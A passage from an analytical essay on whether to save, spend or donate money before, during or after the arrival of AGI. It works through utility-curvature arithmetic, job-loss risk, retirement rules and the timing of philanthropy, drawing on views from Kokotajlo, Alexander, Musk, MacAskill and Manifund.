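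Governments may also stop patient savers from pulling ahead. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel suggest that a similar rule for individuals would keep the wealth of those who save most from outgrowing everyone else's. At 5%, the rule would force the multimillionaire in the table to spend $1 million in the first year. It would not affect the saver with $200,000, who already has to spend 15% of her wealth to live.

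## How much the extra money would be worth to the saver personally

A saver can keep falling behind the rich and still own more than she can use. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably be able to buy a planet after AGI for what a house costs today. Suppose somebody spends half her money on a holiday before AGI and can afford only one planet afterwards instead of two. It is hard to see what she would miss, and the holiday was probably worth more to her than a second planet would be.

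This argument assumes that the saver's wants are limited, so that beyond some point more money does almost nothing for her. It also assumes that she will be rich after the transition, which is a separate and probably more important question.

### How quickly wants run out

The number η in the Ramsey rule measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. If a person's yearly spending becomes G times as large, each dollar is worth G^(−η) times as much to her as before, which gives a figure for m in the rule for saving. A saved dollar that has grown to R dollars is then worth R·G^(−η) dollars spent today. If governments and companies honour her claims in full, saving is worthwhile when

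R > G^η

G includes everything she consumes, whoever pays for it. If her savings and her spending both grow 100-fold, a dollar saved is worth as much to her as 100^(1−η) dollars spent now.

| η | Value of a saved dollar when savings and spending both grow 100 times |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.000001 |

The right-hand column also compares the harm from halving her spending after all that growth with the harm from halving it now. At η = 1, going from two planets to one hurts as much as losing half of today's income. Anyone who finds the planet argument obvious is assuming that η is well above 1.

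Happiness surveys support the argument less than people often suppose. The opening post of the forum thread *Rational retirement plans* claims that happiness stops rising at an income of about $200,000, and concludes that nobody should save for anything more than 20 years away. Commenters replied that happiness keeps rising, roughly with the logarithm of income, so each extra dollar adds less. A logarithmic relationship means η = 1, the value at which saving breaks even in the table. But the surveys cover only the incomes people have now, and a person with a hundred times as much would still have only 24 hours a day to enjoy it, which is a fairly good reason to expect a higher η among the very rich.

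Even with η = 2, saving can be the better choice if her investments grow much faster than her spending. For example, if her investments grow 100-fold, saving is better as long as her spending grows less than tenfold.

### When savings are all she has

Even if the world becomes rich, a particular person may not. Suppose a woman spends $40,000 a year now and will have no wage after the transition. Her savings grow tenfold, and she then spends 5% of them each year. The last two columns give the value of saving one more dollar today.

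| Savings today | Public income afterwards | Her yearly spending afterwards | Value if η = 1 | Value if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | None | $12,500 | 32 | 102 |
| $250,000 | None | $125,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| $25,000 | $400,000 a year | $412,500 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

In the first row, she lives on less than a third of what she spends now, so another dollar is extremely valuable to her. It would lose most of that value if she had ten times the savings, or if she had the same savings and a generous public income. A higher η makes saving look worse if she expects to be rich and better if she expects to be poor, so people who agree on η can still disagree completely about saving if they expect different levels of wealth.

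Money can become more valuable to most people while the economy booms. *Hedging the Singularity* assumes a milder version of the bad case, in which total consumption rises by half when AI takes off but an ordinary household's consumption falls by a quarter. With the paper's η of 4, a dollar is then worth 3.2 times as much to the household as before. Dividends from AI shares also grow 3.2-fold, so the dividends from each share become worth about ten times as much to the household. The arithmetic is correct, but these numbers are assumptions, and AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline.

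### Wants that might never run out

Status is the most familiar exception to saturation. If a thousand houses have the best view on Earth, the thousand highest bidders will get them, however rich everybody else becomes. This gives someone near the top a strong reason to save, but not someone in the middle, who could double her savings and still rank millions of places too low to get one.

Some people think relative wealth will also matter for safety, but this is a weak reason to skip a holiday. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that "property is power", because the rich can pay for laws that transfer even more to them. That is a serious worry about society, but another $10,000 will not protect a small saver if a few billionaires can rewrite the law in their favour.

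Medicine might greatly extend people's lives, and then savings would have to last longer. As long as investments keep earning a return, the savings needed would grow more slowly than lifespans. With a 2% return after inflation, spending $40,000 a year takes about $900,000 in savings for 30 years and $2 million forever. With a 20% return, it takes about $200,000 in either case. But if returns eventually fell to zero, a thousand years of that spending would take $40 million.

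Getting the treatment in time could be a bigger problem than affording it. One commenter on *Rational retirement plans* imagines a company that uses AI to cure ageing but at first can treat only a limited number of patients. It charges each of them a percentage of their assets, so even a poor patient can afford treatment, but a patient's place in the queue depends on both how ill and how wealthy they are. An old saver might die waiting, so a dollar that moved her up the queue could be worth more to her than anything she could buy with it today. A young and healthy saver could probably wait.

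Paying to improve one's own mind is the most radical exception. Another commenter in the debate over money after AGI expects people to want planets as raw material for computers attached to their brains. On this view, money will buy intelligence, energy and a better mood, and those who buy early will use their new abilities to get further ahead. If each doubling of spending brings the same improvement, η is 1 and saving breaks even in the first table, but if the improvement grows in proportion to the money, η is 0 and a saved dollar is worth 100 spent ones.

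Nobody knows whether such upgrades will be possible or how much each would add. The commenter admits that billionaires would seem certain to win such a race, but thinks a modest sum could still help early on, while the improvements resemble ordinary medicine. A saver who takes this seriously has a reason to keep some money invested, but not a good reason to live badly for ten years.

### The fear of a permanent underclass

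Much of the public talk of a "permanent underclass" comes from people who are already comfortable. In the 1960s, Americans used "underclass" for factory workers left behind by postwar automation, according to *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026). A 23-year-old founder tells Sun that this year is a human's "last chance to be a part of the innovation". Sun writes that most economists and AI experts don't expect a permanent underclass.

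Scott Alexander answered the meme in January 2026 with *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks the future will very probably bring either annihilation or plenty for all, with only a small range of outcomes in between where a few oligarchs take everything. Even in those outcomes, he expects ordinary people to be fine. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so in Alexander's worst case the reader owns a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

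After many readers objected to the galaxy example, Alexander restated the argument more plainly in *Open Thread 415*. He argued that if AI doesn't transform the economy, people will still have jobs. If AI makes the economy grow 100 times, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Somebody with no savings could then live as well as today if charity and government redistributed 1% of wealth, or 0.0001% if the economy grew a millionfold. In the United States, charity now redistributes about 2% of income and government about 25%.

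The percentages are arithmetically correct. One per cent of a world 100 times richer, shared equally, would give each person today's average. But redistribution today happens mostly within countries, and it may not last once people can no longer bargain by withholding their work. She would also have the $2.5 million only if her shares grew as fast as the economy and she didn't have to sell them early to pay the rent.

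Alexander concedes that people who lose their jobs early "may have a very bad time" before the growth arrives, and that this period could last longer than their money. He therefore thinks everyone should try not to be very poor. He also thinks being rich enough to join the oligarchs might bring real advantages. Between those extremes, he doubts that going from six-digit to eight-digit wealth buys much more than pride.

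That last claim depends almost entirely on η. Suppose one person has $250,000 and another has $25 million. If their wealth grows 100 times and each spends 5% a year, they will spend $1.25 million and $125 million a year. The richer person's extra benefit would be about 3% of the harm of cutting a budget from $40,000 to $20,000 today if η = 2, but nearly seven times that harm if η = 1. Alexander is right if people who spend a million dollars a year have mostly run out of things to want, which seems likely for anyone who isn't competing for status or trying to enhance their brain.

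### Musk's advice

Elon Musk goes further than Alexander and says that people needn't save at all. In January he told a podcast audience not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, 2026). He expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 and robots to remove any limit on goods and services, so that everybody has an income that buys whatever they want. He repeated the advice on 29 October, calling saving for the distant future "pointless" (Mint, *Should you stop saving for retirement?*, 2026).

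Musk's conclusion more or less follows if everybody receives such an income. In that case, shown in the last row of the table of savings and public income, saving is worthwhile only if η is below 1. His critics mostly dispute that everybody would receive it. Gizmodo's *World’s Richest Man Says Don’t Bother Saving for Retirement* describes how the podcast's host, Peter Diamandis, asked whether the government would tax companies to pay for the income. Musk hesitated and moved on to his advice about retirement. In April he called for the federal government to send out cheques, but no such programme exists.

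Pension experts made similar objections. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026), Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton School accepts that AI could raise productivity and cut costs, but expects security in old age to depend heavily on people's own savings. Kristin Pugh, a wealth manager, points out that earlier inventions raised productivity without spreading the gains evenly. Even Schrager, a self-described AI optimist who has invested in the technology through an index fund, thinks people should ignore Musk (*Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, 2026).

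Gizmodo also argues that saving unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than failing to save. Someone who saves and then gets abundance has missed a few luxuries that she can now have anyway, while someone who doesn't save and never gets abundance ends up old and poor. This argument is persuasive for moderate saving, but it understates the loss to someone who dies in the transition or who gives up something she can't buy later, such as a last trip with her grandmother.

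Many Americans have little to cut back on. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of adults had saved enough to cover three months of expenses.

### Losing a job before abundance arrives

Those three months could matter more than anything that happens after the transition, because jobs may disappear years before robots make housing and food cheap. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) simulates an economy in which companies adopt AI quickly and the government does nothing. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, and consumption drops by 5–12% over ten years, or by 15–30% if adoption is extremely fast. Many households can't pay their bills, even though AI works very well. With a large and almost immediate government response, workers keep more than 40% of income. The simulation is a stress test and doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

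Savings are a kind of insurance against losing a job to AI, and the saver keeps the money if she doesn't lose it. Suppose a worker spends $40,000 a year and has a 20% chance of losing her job to AI, after which she would live on $15,000 a year from other sources for two years. If she loses the job, the first dollar she saved is worth 2.7 times as much to her as a dollar spent now with η = 1, and 7.1 times as much with η = 2. If she keeps the job, suppose the saved dollar is worth the same as a dollar spent now. On average, it is then worth 1.3 times as much with η = 1 and 2.2 times as much with η = 2, so she should save even if the money earns no return.

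Each extra dollar is worth less to her as her fund grows. With $50,000 she could keep spending $40,000 throughout the two years, and another dollar would be worth no more to her than it is today. The risk of job loss is therefore a reason to save a definite amount rather than as much as possible, and to hold it in something she can sell without a large loss.

Workers who fear AI don't seem to be building such funds. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) surveyed American household heads and found that workers worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect their saving rate to fall over the next year, after adjusting for income, age and other differences. The share of all workers who expected a fall rose from 11% in December 2024 to 21% a year later. *AI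 Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) had predicted that people in jobs at risk of automation would save more as a precaution.

These workers may expect to save less without sharing Musk's optimism. High prices were an important reason in 2025, when 35% of those who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. People who think they are about to lose their income may also expect to have nothing left over to save. The survey counted investing separately from saving, so a worried engineer who moved her monthly savings into AI shares could have reported saving less. Chapleau and colleagues also measured what people expected to do, which may differ from what they actually do.

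Borella, De Nardi and colleagues estimate in *Why Do Households Save and Work?* that people save less against wage risk than simpler models imply, because they can respond to a fall in wages by working more or relying on a partner's earnings. Neither response would work well if AI took over one partner's occupation and then the other's. A couple who are both translators should probably hold more cash than a translator married to a plumber.

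### How much to cut retirement saving

Several people have proposed rules for how much to save for retirement. One forum user suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before retirement, then saving that fraction of the usual amount. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it will arrive by then would save half as much.

The rule makes most sense if savings will be worthless after transformative AI, so that only ordinary futures count. Retirement then deserves x times its usual weight, and the best plan changes like this:

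retirement spending ÷ present spending = usual ratio × x^(1/η)

Take a worker with an income of $40,000 who would save $4,000 a year for 30 years if AI didn't exist. At 5% after inflation, this pays her about $21,000 a year for 20 years. With x = 50%, the rule tells her to save $2,000. The formula gives these amounts:

| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No state pension | $2,100 | $2,900 |
| State pension of $20,000 a year | $500 | $2,000 |

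So the rule is about right in two of the four cases. It is too low for a cautious person with no pension, who would find it very hard to halve her only income in old age. It is too high for a relaxed person with a good pension, who loses much less by cutting back. All four amounts would be higher if savings kept some value after the transition. If a dollar saved for that future is worth as much as one spent now, the saver should keep saving the full $4,000.

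The rule's inventor makes exceptions for people who expect to lose their job soon and for people whose employers add to their savings. An employer who matches each dollar immediately doubles its value, so saving can be worthwhile even for someone quite pessimistic about the 2050s. Commenters on *Rational retirement plans* add that savers can use the money long before they retire, for example to take time choosing a new career after AI ends their old one, so being able to withdraw the money matters more than what the account is called.

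Another writer, who expects AGI within a decade, goes further and argues that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar now than to keep it until after 2050. He says they should take a trip to Italy, for example, because the money will add little to their lives if AGI goes well, and they may be dead if it goes badly. One reader replied that $1,000 might become $1 million by 2040 and buy things that don't exist yet. He also wanted to buy little now, apart from enough wealth to stop working.

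That growth requires a return of 64% a year for 14 years. With η = 2, it would justify waiting if the reader's spending grew less than 32-fold over the same period. The writer answered that most people have no investment with an expected return close to that. He also doubted that starting the boom with $107,500 invested instead of $100,000 would noticeably change anyone's share of the future, since a world unequal enough to reward those savers for ever would probably let much richer people take their money. He still recommends an emergency fund, and his advice is only about retirements that people imagine will resemble those of 2026. Within those limits, the advice is reasonable for somebody with a pension and a year's expenses in the bank. A thirty-year-old with neither should probably build up an emergency fund before booking the flight.

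## Whether money buys more influence before or after the transition

Kokotajlo thinks that savers who already have a pension and an emergency fund, and want to change something in the world with their spare money, should spend it before AGI arrives. He roughly estimated that people competing to shape AI were spending billions of dollars, while perhaps a hundred trillion was being saved for afterwards, because people keep most of their wealth by default. If influence depends on a person's share of the money spent to gain it, $1 million is one part in 5,000 of a $5 billion total, but only one part in 100 million of a $100 trillion total.

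In *All of L Rudolf L's Comments + Replies*, L Rudolf L calls the claim that saving for after AGI is a bad strategy "very reasonable and likely correct (though not obvious)", and particularly likes the point about competition.

However, this comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets the billions people spend on influence against the hundred trillion dollars they own, most of which they will use for homes, businesses and families. One of Kokotajlo's readers pointed out that less than 3% of today's income goes to broadly altruistic purposes. At 3%, people would spend $3 trillion on influence afterwards, which is 600 times as much as $5 billion, rather than the 20,000 times implied by the full hundred trillion.

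Kokotajlo also expects that if things go well for most people, it will be because regulation ends the race to AGI or because whoever controls the AI is benevolent enough to give up power. Money spent after those decisions can't affect them.

### What money can buy now

A person who wants future beings to have certain rights can press AI companies to change the specifications and training that give their models values. They can do this indirectly by paying researchers to test whether a model follows its specification, lawyers to draft legislation, or campaigners to publicise a company's broken promises, though the company can still ignore them all.

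These efforts are cheap by the standards of politics. One million dollars would be 0.2–1% of the $100–500 million that AI safety received in 2025. MacAskill thinks the good opportunities available now add up to perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund considers this too low and cites the 2026 American election, on which it expects people to spend $20 billion. A million dollars would be 0.005% of that. Most election money has nothing to do with AI, but a donor who wants to elect a candidate because of their AI policy still has to compete with it. Kokotajlo's "billions" therefore seems about right for work aimed directly at AI, but too low for politics as a whole.

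Some work also has to start early because it is slow. One reader of Manifund's essay suggested testing which crops grow in conditions like those of a nuclear winter, and building pilot factories. The reader expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher close to AGI.

A shortage of funding doesn't prove that more funding would achieve much. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* claims in its title that the field should have over a thousand times as much money (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). People might reasonably be willing to pay that much to avoid a catastrophe, but their willingness to pay doesn't show whether the extra money would help prevent one. A commenter on the post says that charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, save a life for about $5,000 and with far less uncertainty.

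### A million dollars in each period

The reader who mentioned the 3% also tried to compare the two periods in numbers. The first step is to estimate what $1 million would be worth after the transition:

- The world's wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is one part in 500 million. Good investments could raise this share and confiscation could lower it, so suppose it stays the same.
- Few people will spend money on impartial ends, meaning the good of everyone, including strangers and future generations. Those who do may also be able to make good trades with everybody else. Suppose this makes the money at least ten times as influential, or equivalent to one part in 50 million.

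The second step is to estimate what the same money would do now. The reader supposed that donors will give about $10 billion to AI safety before lock-in, the point after which nobody can change the main features of the future. If another $10 billion would cut existential risk (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster) by one percentage point, $1 million would cut it by a ten-thousandth as much, or one in a million.

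One in a million is 50 times one in 50 million, so giving now does 50 times as much good. The reader wrote "~100x", apparently because the break-even point was earlier rounded to one in 100 million.

The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, before holding the money became better.

| Input | Reader's figure | Holding is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in existential risk from another $10 billion | 1 percentage point | Below 0.02 points |
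| Extra influence from rare values and trades | 10 times | Above 500 times |
| Growth in the saver's share of wealth | None | Above 50 times |
| World wealth today | $500 trillion | Below $10 trillion |

World wealth is known well enough that errors in the estimate can't reverse the answer. The effect on existential risk is a guess, and the least supported one. We can check it by counting only the 8 billion people alive today. If $10 billion cut the risk by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of them on average, at $125 each. At the break-even point of 0.02 points, each life would cost $6,250, slightly more than GiveWell's charities need to save one. So anyone who accepts the other inputs and thinks that AI safety saves present lives more cheaply than those charities should also prefer giving now to holding the money.

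The effect would be smaller if much more money arrived before lock-in. Suppose that each doubling of total funding cuts the risk by one percentage point. An extra $1 million then cuts it by 1.4 in a million if the field has $10 billion, but by only 0.14 in a million if it has $100 billion. In the second case, giving now is 7 times better than holding.

The tenfold bonus for rare values is uncertain, because a donor who cares about strangers still controls only one part in 500 million of the world's resources, even if everyone else spends their wealth on palaces. Her rare values help if they leave cheap opportunities that nobody else has taken. Trades could help more. People who care mainly about Earth might give up their claims to distant space at a low price, and if she got ten units of space for each unit of Earth, her influence by her own standards would grow tenfold. For it to grow 500-fold,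 she would need 500 units of space for each unit of Earth, which means they would have to give space away almost for free.

Owning a share of the wealth may not bring an equal share of influence. Lucius Bushnaq, in a reply to L Rudolf L, argued that if a group of AI systems became much more productive than the whole existing economy, a person's legal share of the old economy would hardly help them steer the future. If the million brought only a hundredth of the influence that the reader assumed, giving now would be 5,000 times better.

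Several moderate changes together can still reverse the answer. If another $10 billion would cut the risk by only 0.1 points, trades multiply influence by 50, and the saver doubles her share of wealth, holding is twice as good as giving. The reader accepted that other people could reasonably reach this conclusion, and wanted to put some money towards the later period. It makes sense for donors as a group to split their money, since each use becomes less valuable as more money goes into it. A small donor gives too little to change the value of either use, so if she cares only about the expected result, she should put everything into whichever looks better.

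### The conditions for patience

Philanthropists were arguing about whether to give now or later well before the current debate about AI. Trammell's work on patient philanthropy starts from the fact that most people are impatient and will pay interest to have money sooner. A donor who cares equally about people in every period can profit from this by lending or investing. Waiting a year is better when

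(1 + r)·(1 − x) / (1 + c) > 1

Here r is the yearly return after inflation, x is the yearly chance of losing the money or its purpose, and c is the yearly rate at which the cost of doing the same amount of good rises. The money can lose its purpose if, for instance, the donor's values change or her foundation drifts from its founder's aims. With r at 7%, x at 2% and c at 3%, the money does about 1.8% more good for each year the donor waits, and 1.7 times as much after 30 years.

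That gain is tiny compared with the change Kokotajlo expects. If the transition came in ten years and made influence 50 times more expensive, savings would have to outgrow the world's wealth by 48% a year to buy the same amount of influence. Waiting therefore buys more influence only if its price rises much less than this, or if the saver finds investments that do far better than everyone else's.

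MacAskill argued that the present is probably not the most influential time, because a great many people may live after us and they will know more than we do. If he is right, donors should save until a better moment comes and learn in the meantime. The argument is weaker for someone who already has good evidence that a decisive transition is near. His recent advice that large donors should wait is about spending during the transition, not after it.

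Holding money until after the transition makes sense only if important choices are still open then and owners of wealth can affect them. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI researcher Christiano gives some reason to expect this. He starts with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls today's resources also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. The model hasn't fit the economy so far, but he thinks AI could change this, and that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI may have very long-lasting consequences. A saver who held a stake at that point might keep her influence for centuries. However, Christiano was trying to predict the future and didn't recommend that anyone save, and the saver's stake would still be as small as the reader calculated.

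### When survival is not enough

The reader's calculation counts any surviving future as a success. People who think most surviving futures would be far worse than the best one have a better reason to hold money. A civilisation could be rich and peaceful and still mistreat digital minds, or leave nearly all of space unused. If the value of a future depends on three such things multiplied together, and people achieve a fifth of what is possible on each, the result is worth only 0.8% of the best future.

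Better knowledge may not fix this. Replying to a reader, Forethought argued that many or most people might not act on moral truths even if they exist. Manifund calls MacAskill's position the "narrow target" view and thinks it explains much of his disagreement with people who worry mainly about extinction.

The view changes the comparison between giving and holding. Giving now is better when

d·v > s·(1 − v)

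where

- d is how much the gift cuts existential risk;
- s is the share of the future's resources that the savings would let her direct;
- v is the value of a typical surviving future, as a fraction of the best possible one.

The gift makes survival more likely, and survival is worth v. The savings let her take a share s of the future's resources from typical use to the best use, which improves that share by 1 − v. With the reader's figures for d and s, the result depends on v like this:

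| Value of a typical surviving future (v) | Value of giving now ÷ value of holding |
|---|---|
| 90% | 450 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 10% | 5.6 |
| 2% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.5 |

The reader's answer of 50 is therefore correct if a typical surviving future is half as good as the best one. If it is less than about 2% as good, saving the money until after the transition is better than spending it before, even with the other inputs unchanged.

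But the left side of the formula counts only gifts that prevent extinction. Kokotajlo's own examples, such as securing rights for future beings, aim to make surviving futures better. Suppose donors spent $10 billion persuading companies and governments to adopt better values, and this raised v from 1% to 1.02%. Each million would then do as much good as a million held until later. Someone who wants to hold money must therefore believe that even this small improvement is out of reach now, or that we know too little to tell which changes would be improvements. The second belief is quite reasonable. A campaigner who persuaded a company to adopt the wrong values would do harm, and what would help may become clearer during the transition.

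Forethought also expects that blackmail could remain a problem. A group might threaten to create suffering unless people who care about it hand over resources. Altruistic savers could be targets of such threats, which would make trades less attractive to them, so the tenfold bonus in the reader's calculation might be too high.

### Causes that may need money later

Many donors want to help people or animals and aren't trying to steer AI. For them, the value of saving depends on whether the problem will still exist after the transition and whether anyone else will pay to solve it. A commenter on *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines* thinks that billions of people could be out of work and in need just as returns on capital are rising, so a donor who had saved could help more of them. The commenter also points out that AGI could go well for humans but not for animals.

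Savings are probably more useful for animals than for people in poverty, because so many others would want to help the poor. L Rudolf L's original essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, calculates that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled 16 times, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth $500,000. A small donor's savings would make no visible difference to such a programme. If the billionaires refused to pay for it, her savings could still help a few families, but they would be much too small to fund the programme.

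One of L Rudolf L's readers made a similar point about altruistic goals in general. If other people are likely to sympathise with a goal, personal savings will probably matter less than other things its supporters could do. L Rudolf L agreed about individuals, but thought that foundations should weigh how much more their money might achieve once it can buy AI labour against the greater influence they have over AI now.

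A donor who pays for malaria nets has a simpler reason to give early. The children at risk this year need nets now, and if AGI later ends malaria, money saved for nets will no longer be needed.

### What a small saver can influence

Another reader said he had hardly any control over the development of AGI and would rather invest in things like semiconductors. Kokotajlo answered that however little control the reader had now, he would have orders of magnitude less after AGI. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that donating a small sum now is better than spending it on a holiday.

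The table shows how large $10,000 would be in four different contests.

| Competing money | Total | Share held by $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety funding in 2025 | $100–500 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 |
| American election in 2026 | $20 billion | 1 in 2 million |
| Kokotajlo's figure for savings after AGI | $100 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |
| All of today's wealth | $500 trillion | 1 in 50 billion |

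In the first row, a small donor can pay for something specific, such as two months' work by a researcher who earns $60,000 a year. Whether that adds anything depends on what would have happened without her. The default assumption in one forum post on small donors is that large funders have already paid for the best projects. If a foundation would have hired the researcher anyway, her gift frees $10,000 for the next project on its list, which will usually be less valuable. She can do better if she knows about a good project that is too small or too new for a foundation to have noticed.

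After the transition, a saver with $10,000 couldn't hope to win a contest for control against someone with $100 billion, who has ten million times as much. But she might still have a vote. One of L Rudolf L's readers expects existing governments to control most resources at first, and in a democracy her vote would count for as much as a billionaire's.

Money could still be useful to a saver who wants to do something good with her own share, whatever other people do with theirs, because even a small share of an enormous total may be enough for her. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* would almost certainly save $1,000 if it became $1 trillion by 2050 and could buy fractions of galaxies, but finds it very unclear whether capital will still be worth anything. In an older forum discussion, one participant argued that a person who wants to create as many happy beings as possible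 gets nearly the same result from every dollar, because her purchases are too small to raise prices.

If people divided the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars in proportion to today's wealth, a saver with $10,000 would get two, or the equivalent of 20 if she made the tenfold trades. On the reader's numbers, giving the $10,000 away now would cut the risk of losing all the stars by one in 100 million, an expected gain of 1,000 stars. Other people would decide how nearly all of those 1,000 were used, so she should prefer the 20 only if she expects the others to use theirs very badly.

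## Holding money to spend during the intelligence explosion

Donors can save money to give during the intelligence explosion, instead of giving before AGI or waiting until long afterwards. In July 2026, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued on Forethought's podcast that AGI is not a deadline for giving, and that most philanthropic money should be spent during the explosion. They expect investments to have grown enormously by then, and they think AI will make it possible to spend a lot of money well in a short time.

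This plan requires an explosion that lasts long enough for donors to act in it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect very rapid technological progress once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. In their summary of the paper, they give the example of a century's worth of progress in a decade, and say to expect something like it even if AI systems don't improve themselves and companies stop adding computing power. At that pace, five years' worth of ordinary progress would happen while a foundation took six months to approve a grant. If the century of progress took only one year, fifty years' worth would happen in those six months.

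### What the money could buy

Today, a charity that suddenly receives ten times its usual budget can't immediately do ten times as much, because it has to find good people, wait for them to leave their old jobs, train them and hire managers for them. MacAskill and Davidson expect this bottleneck to disappear once AI can truly substitute for human workers, since the charity could then run more copies of the AI.

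Mental work would also become much cheaper compared with everything else. How much this helps depends on what a project spends its money on. If mental work becomes 100 times cheaper and other costs stay the same, the same budget stretches like this:

| Share of costs that is mental work today | How much more the same money buys |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

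A vaccine trial still needs patients, nurses and months of waiting, so it might belong in the first row, while philosophy belongs near the last row. MacAskill and Davidson want donors to direct AI researchers towards fields that would make the transition go better, which they call "differential intellectual development". Their examples include defences against biological attacks, information security and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They also mention neglected armchair subjects such as population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people.

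The armchair subjects are also where good work is hardest to tell from bad. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, November 2026), James Tillman argues that some recent models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they did in training. A rich donor could then buy better answers as well as more of them. But Tillman expects this to work best where people can easily recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics. A donor who paid for ten thousand papers on population ethics might have no good way to choose between them.

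MacAskill and Davidson also expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" before large institutions adapt to the new prices. They think the patent system would stop making sense, for instance. A patent usually gives an inventor a 20-year monopoly, which is far too generous if AI can produce the same invention for a few thousand dollars. A quick donor might pay for thousands of drug designs and publish them before anyone could patent them. If only a small elite had access to superintelligent medical and financial advice, a donor could pay for others to have it too. These bargains would disappear once governments and big foundations did the same things, so a donor who needed a year to decide would miss most of them.

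### Their own doubts, and the small donor

MacAskill and Davidson give several reasons why waiting might fail. New money from other owners of AI shares could crowd out the donor's, as in Manifund's example of the billionaire whose share of funding shrinks. Spending too much too quickly could attract fraudsters or distort a field. A richer world might also leave donors with worse opportunities, because others will already have funded the best ones.

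MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that people can only learn one after another. Someone testing a new way to teach reading, for example, has to wait for children to learn to read. If each test takes a year, a donor can go through ten rounds of improvement in a ten-year intelligence explosion but only one in a one-year explosion, however many AI workers they employ. A donor who saved their money until then might therefore have little idea how to use it.

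By their own account, waiting makes much less sense for small donors, probably because only a large donor can use up the good opportunities available today. Suppose other people give a field $300 million a year, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the field's total funding. A billionaire who adds $3 billion makes the total eleven times as large, so her last dollar does only one-eleventh as much good as her first. She should save that last dollar even if it will do only a fifth as much good later as her first dollar does now. Someone who adds $1,000 hardly changes the total, so each of her dollars does about as much good now as the billionaire's first, and she should save them only if they will do more good than that later.

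The bargains would also be harder for her to use. Commissioning a thousand drug designs may cost millions even when each one is cheap. She could pool her money with other donors, but somebody would have to run the pool and make decisions, which would slow her spending somewhat.

### How much to give before 2030

In a draft that Forethought shared with Manifund, MacAskill estimates that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, though he may revise this figure. Manifund thinks it should be more like 30–50%. For a donor with a $1 billion budget, that would mean giving $300–500 million instead of $50 million.

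High investment returns matter less to this disagreement than one might expect. Suppose each doubling of what the donor spends before 2030 does an amount of good A, and each doubling of what she spends afterwards does an amount B. The best share to spend early is then

early share = A / (A + B)

Investment returns don't appear in the formula because tenfold growth multiplies the later budget by ten however the donor divides her money. Spending 5% early is right if doubling the later budget does 19 times as much good as doubling the early one, 30% is right if it does 2.3 times as much, and 50% is right if the two do equal good. The formula assumes the donor supplies nearly all the funding for whatever she supports. If others supply much of it, returns matter more.

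Manifund believes early money does a lot of good partly because organisations need time to grow. They have to work out what to do, learn to trust one another and earn the trust of outsiders. Giving early also lets donors see what worked and improve. Manifund doubts that donors can quickly go from giving small amounts to huge ones, and cites the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who tried.

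The need for practice is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't justify giving away half the money. Suppose a donor can triple the size of each round of grants without choosing worse grants, and AI lets her complete a round every three months during a one-year explosion. If she starts with $1 million when the explosion begins, her four rounds add up to $40 million. If she has already made two rounds, of $1 million and $3 million, the next four add up to $360 million. The two early rounds cost $4 million, which is only 0.4% of a $1 billion budget.

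New organisations need more than this, because they have to pay their staff while they learn. MacAskill accepts that the best use of money now will often be to prepare donors to give more money, faster and better, at the crucial time. Manifund replies that ordinary donations do much the same thing. A research group that a donor funds today for its present work may be the one that can use $100 million in 2030. If most good charities are like that, MacAskill's own reasoning supports giving well over 5%.

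MacAskill's earlier work with Moorhouse also supports preparation. They argue that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to later AI systems. Owen Cotton-Barratt gives an example in *Three types of automated alignment work*, another Forethought article from November 2026. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Cotton-Barratt thinks AI will soon be good at running alignment experiments but will find it harder to work out what the experiments should measure. Anyone who develops better measures now will make the many cheap experiments that come later more useful.

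Manifund suggests giving $100 million to its own grant programme, so it has an interest in people giving sooner. Its points about organisations and practice are still reasonable.

### Whether anything will still be undecided

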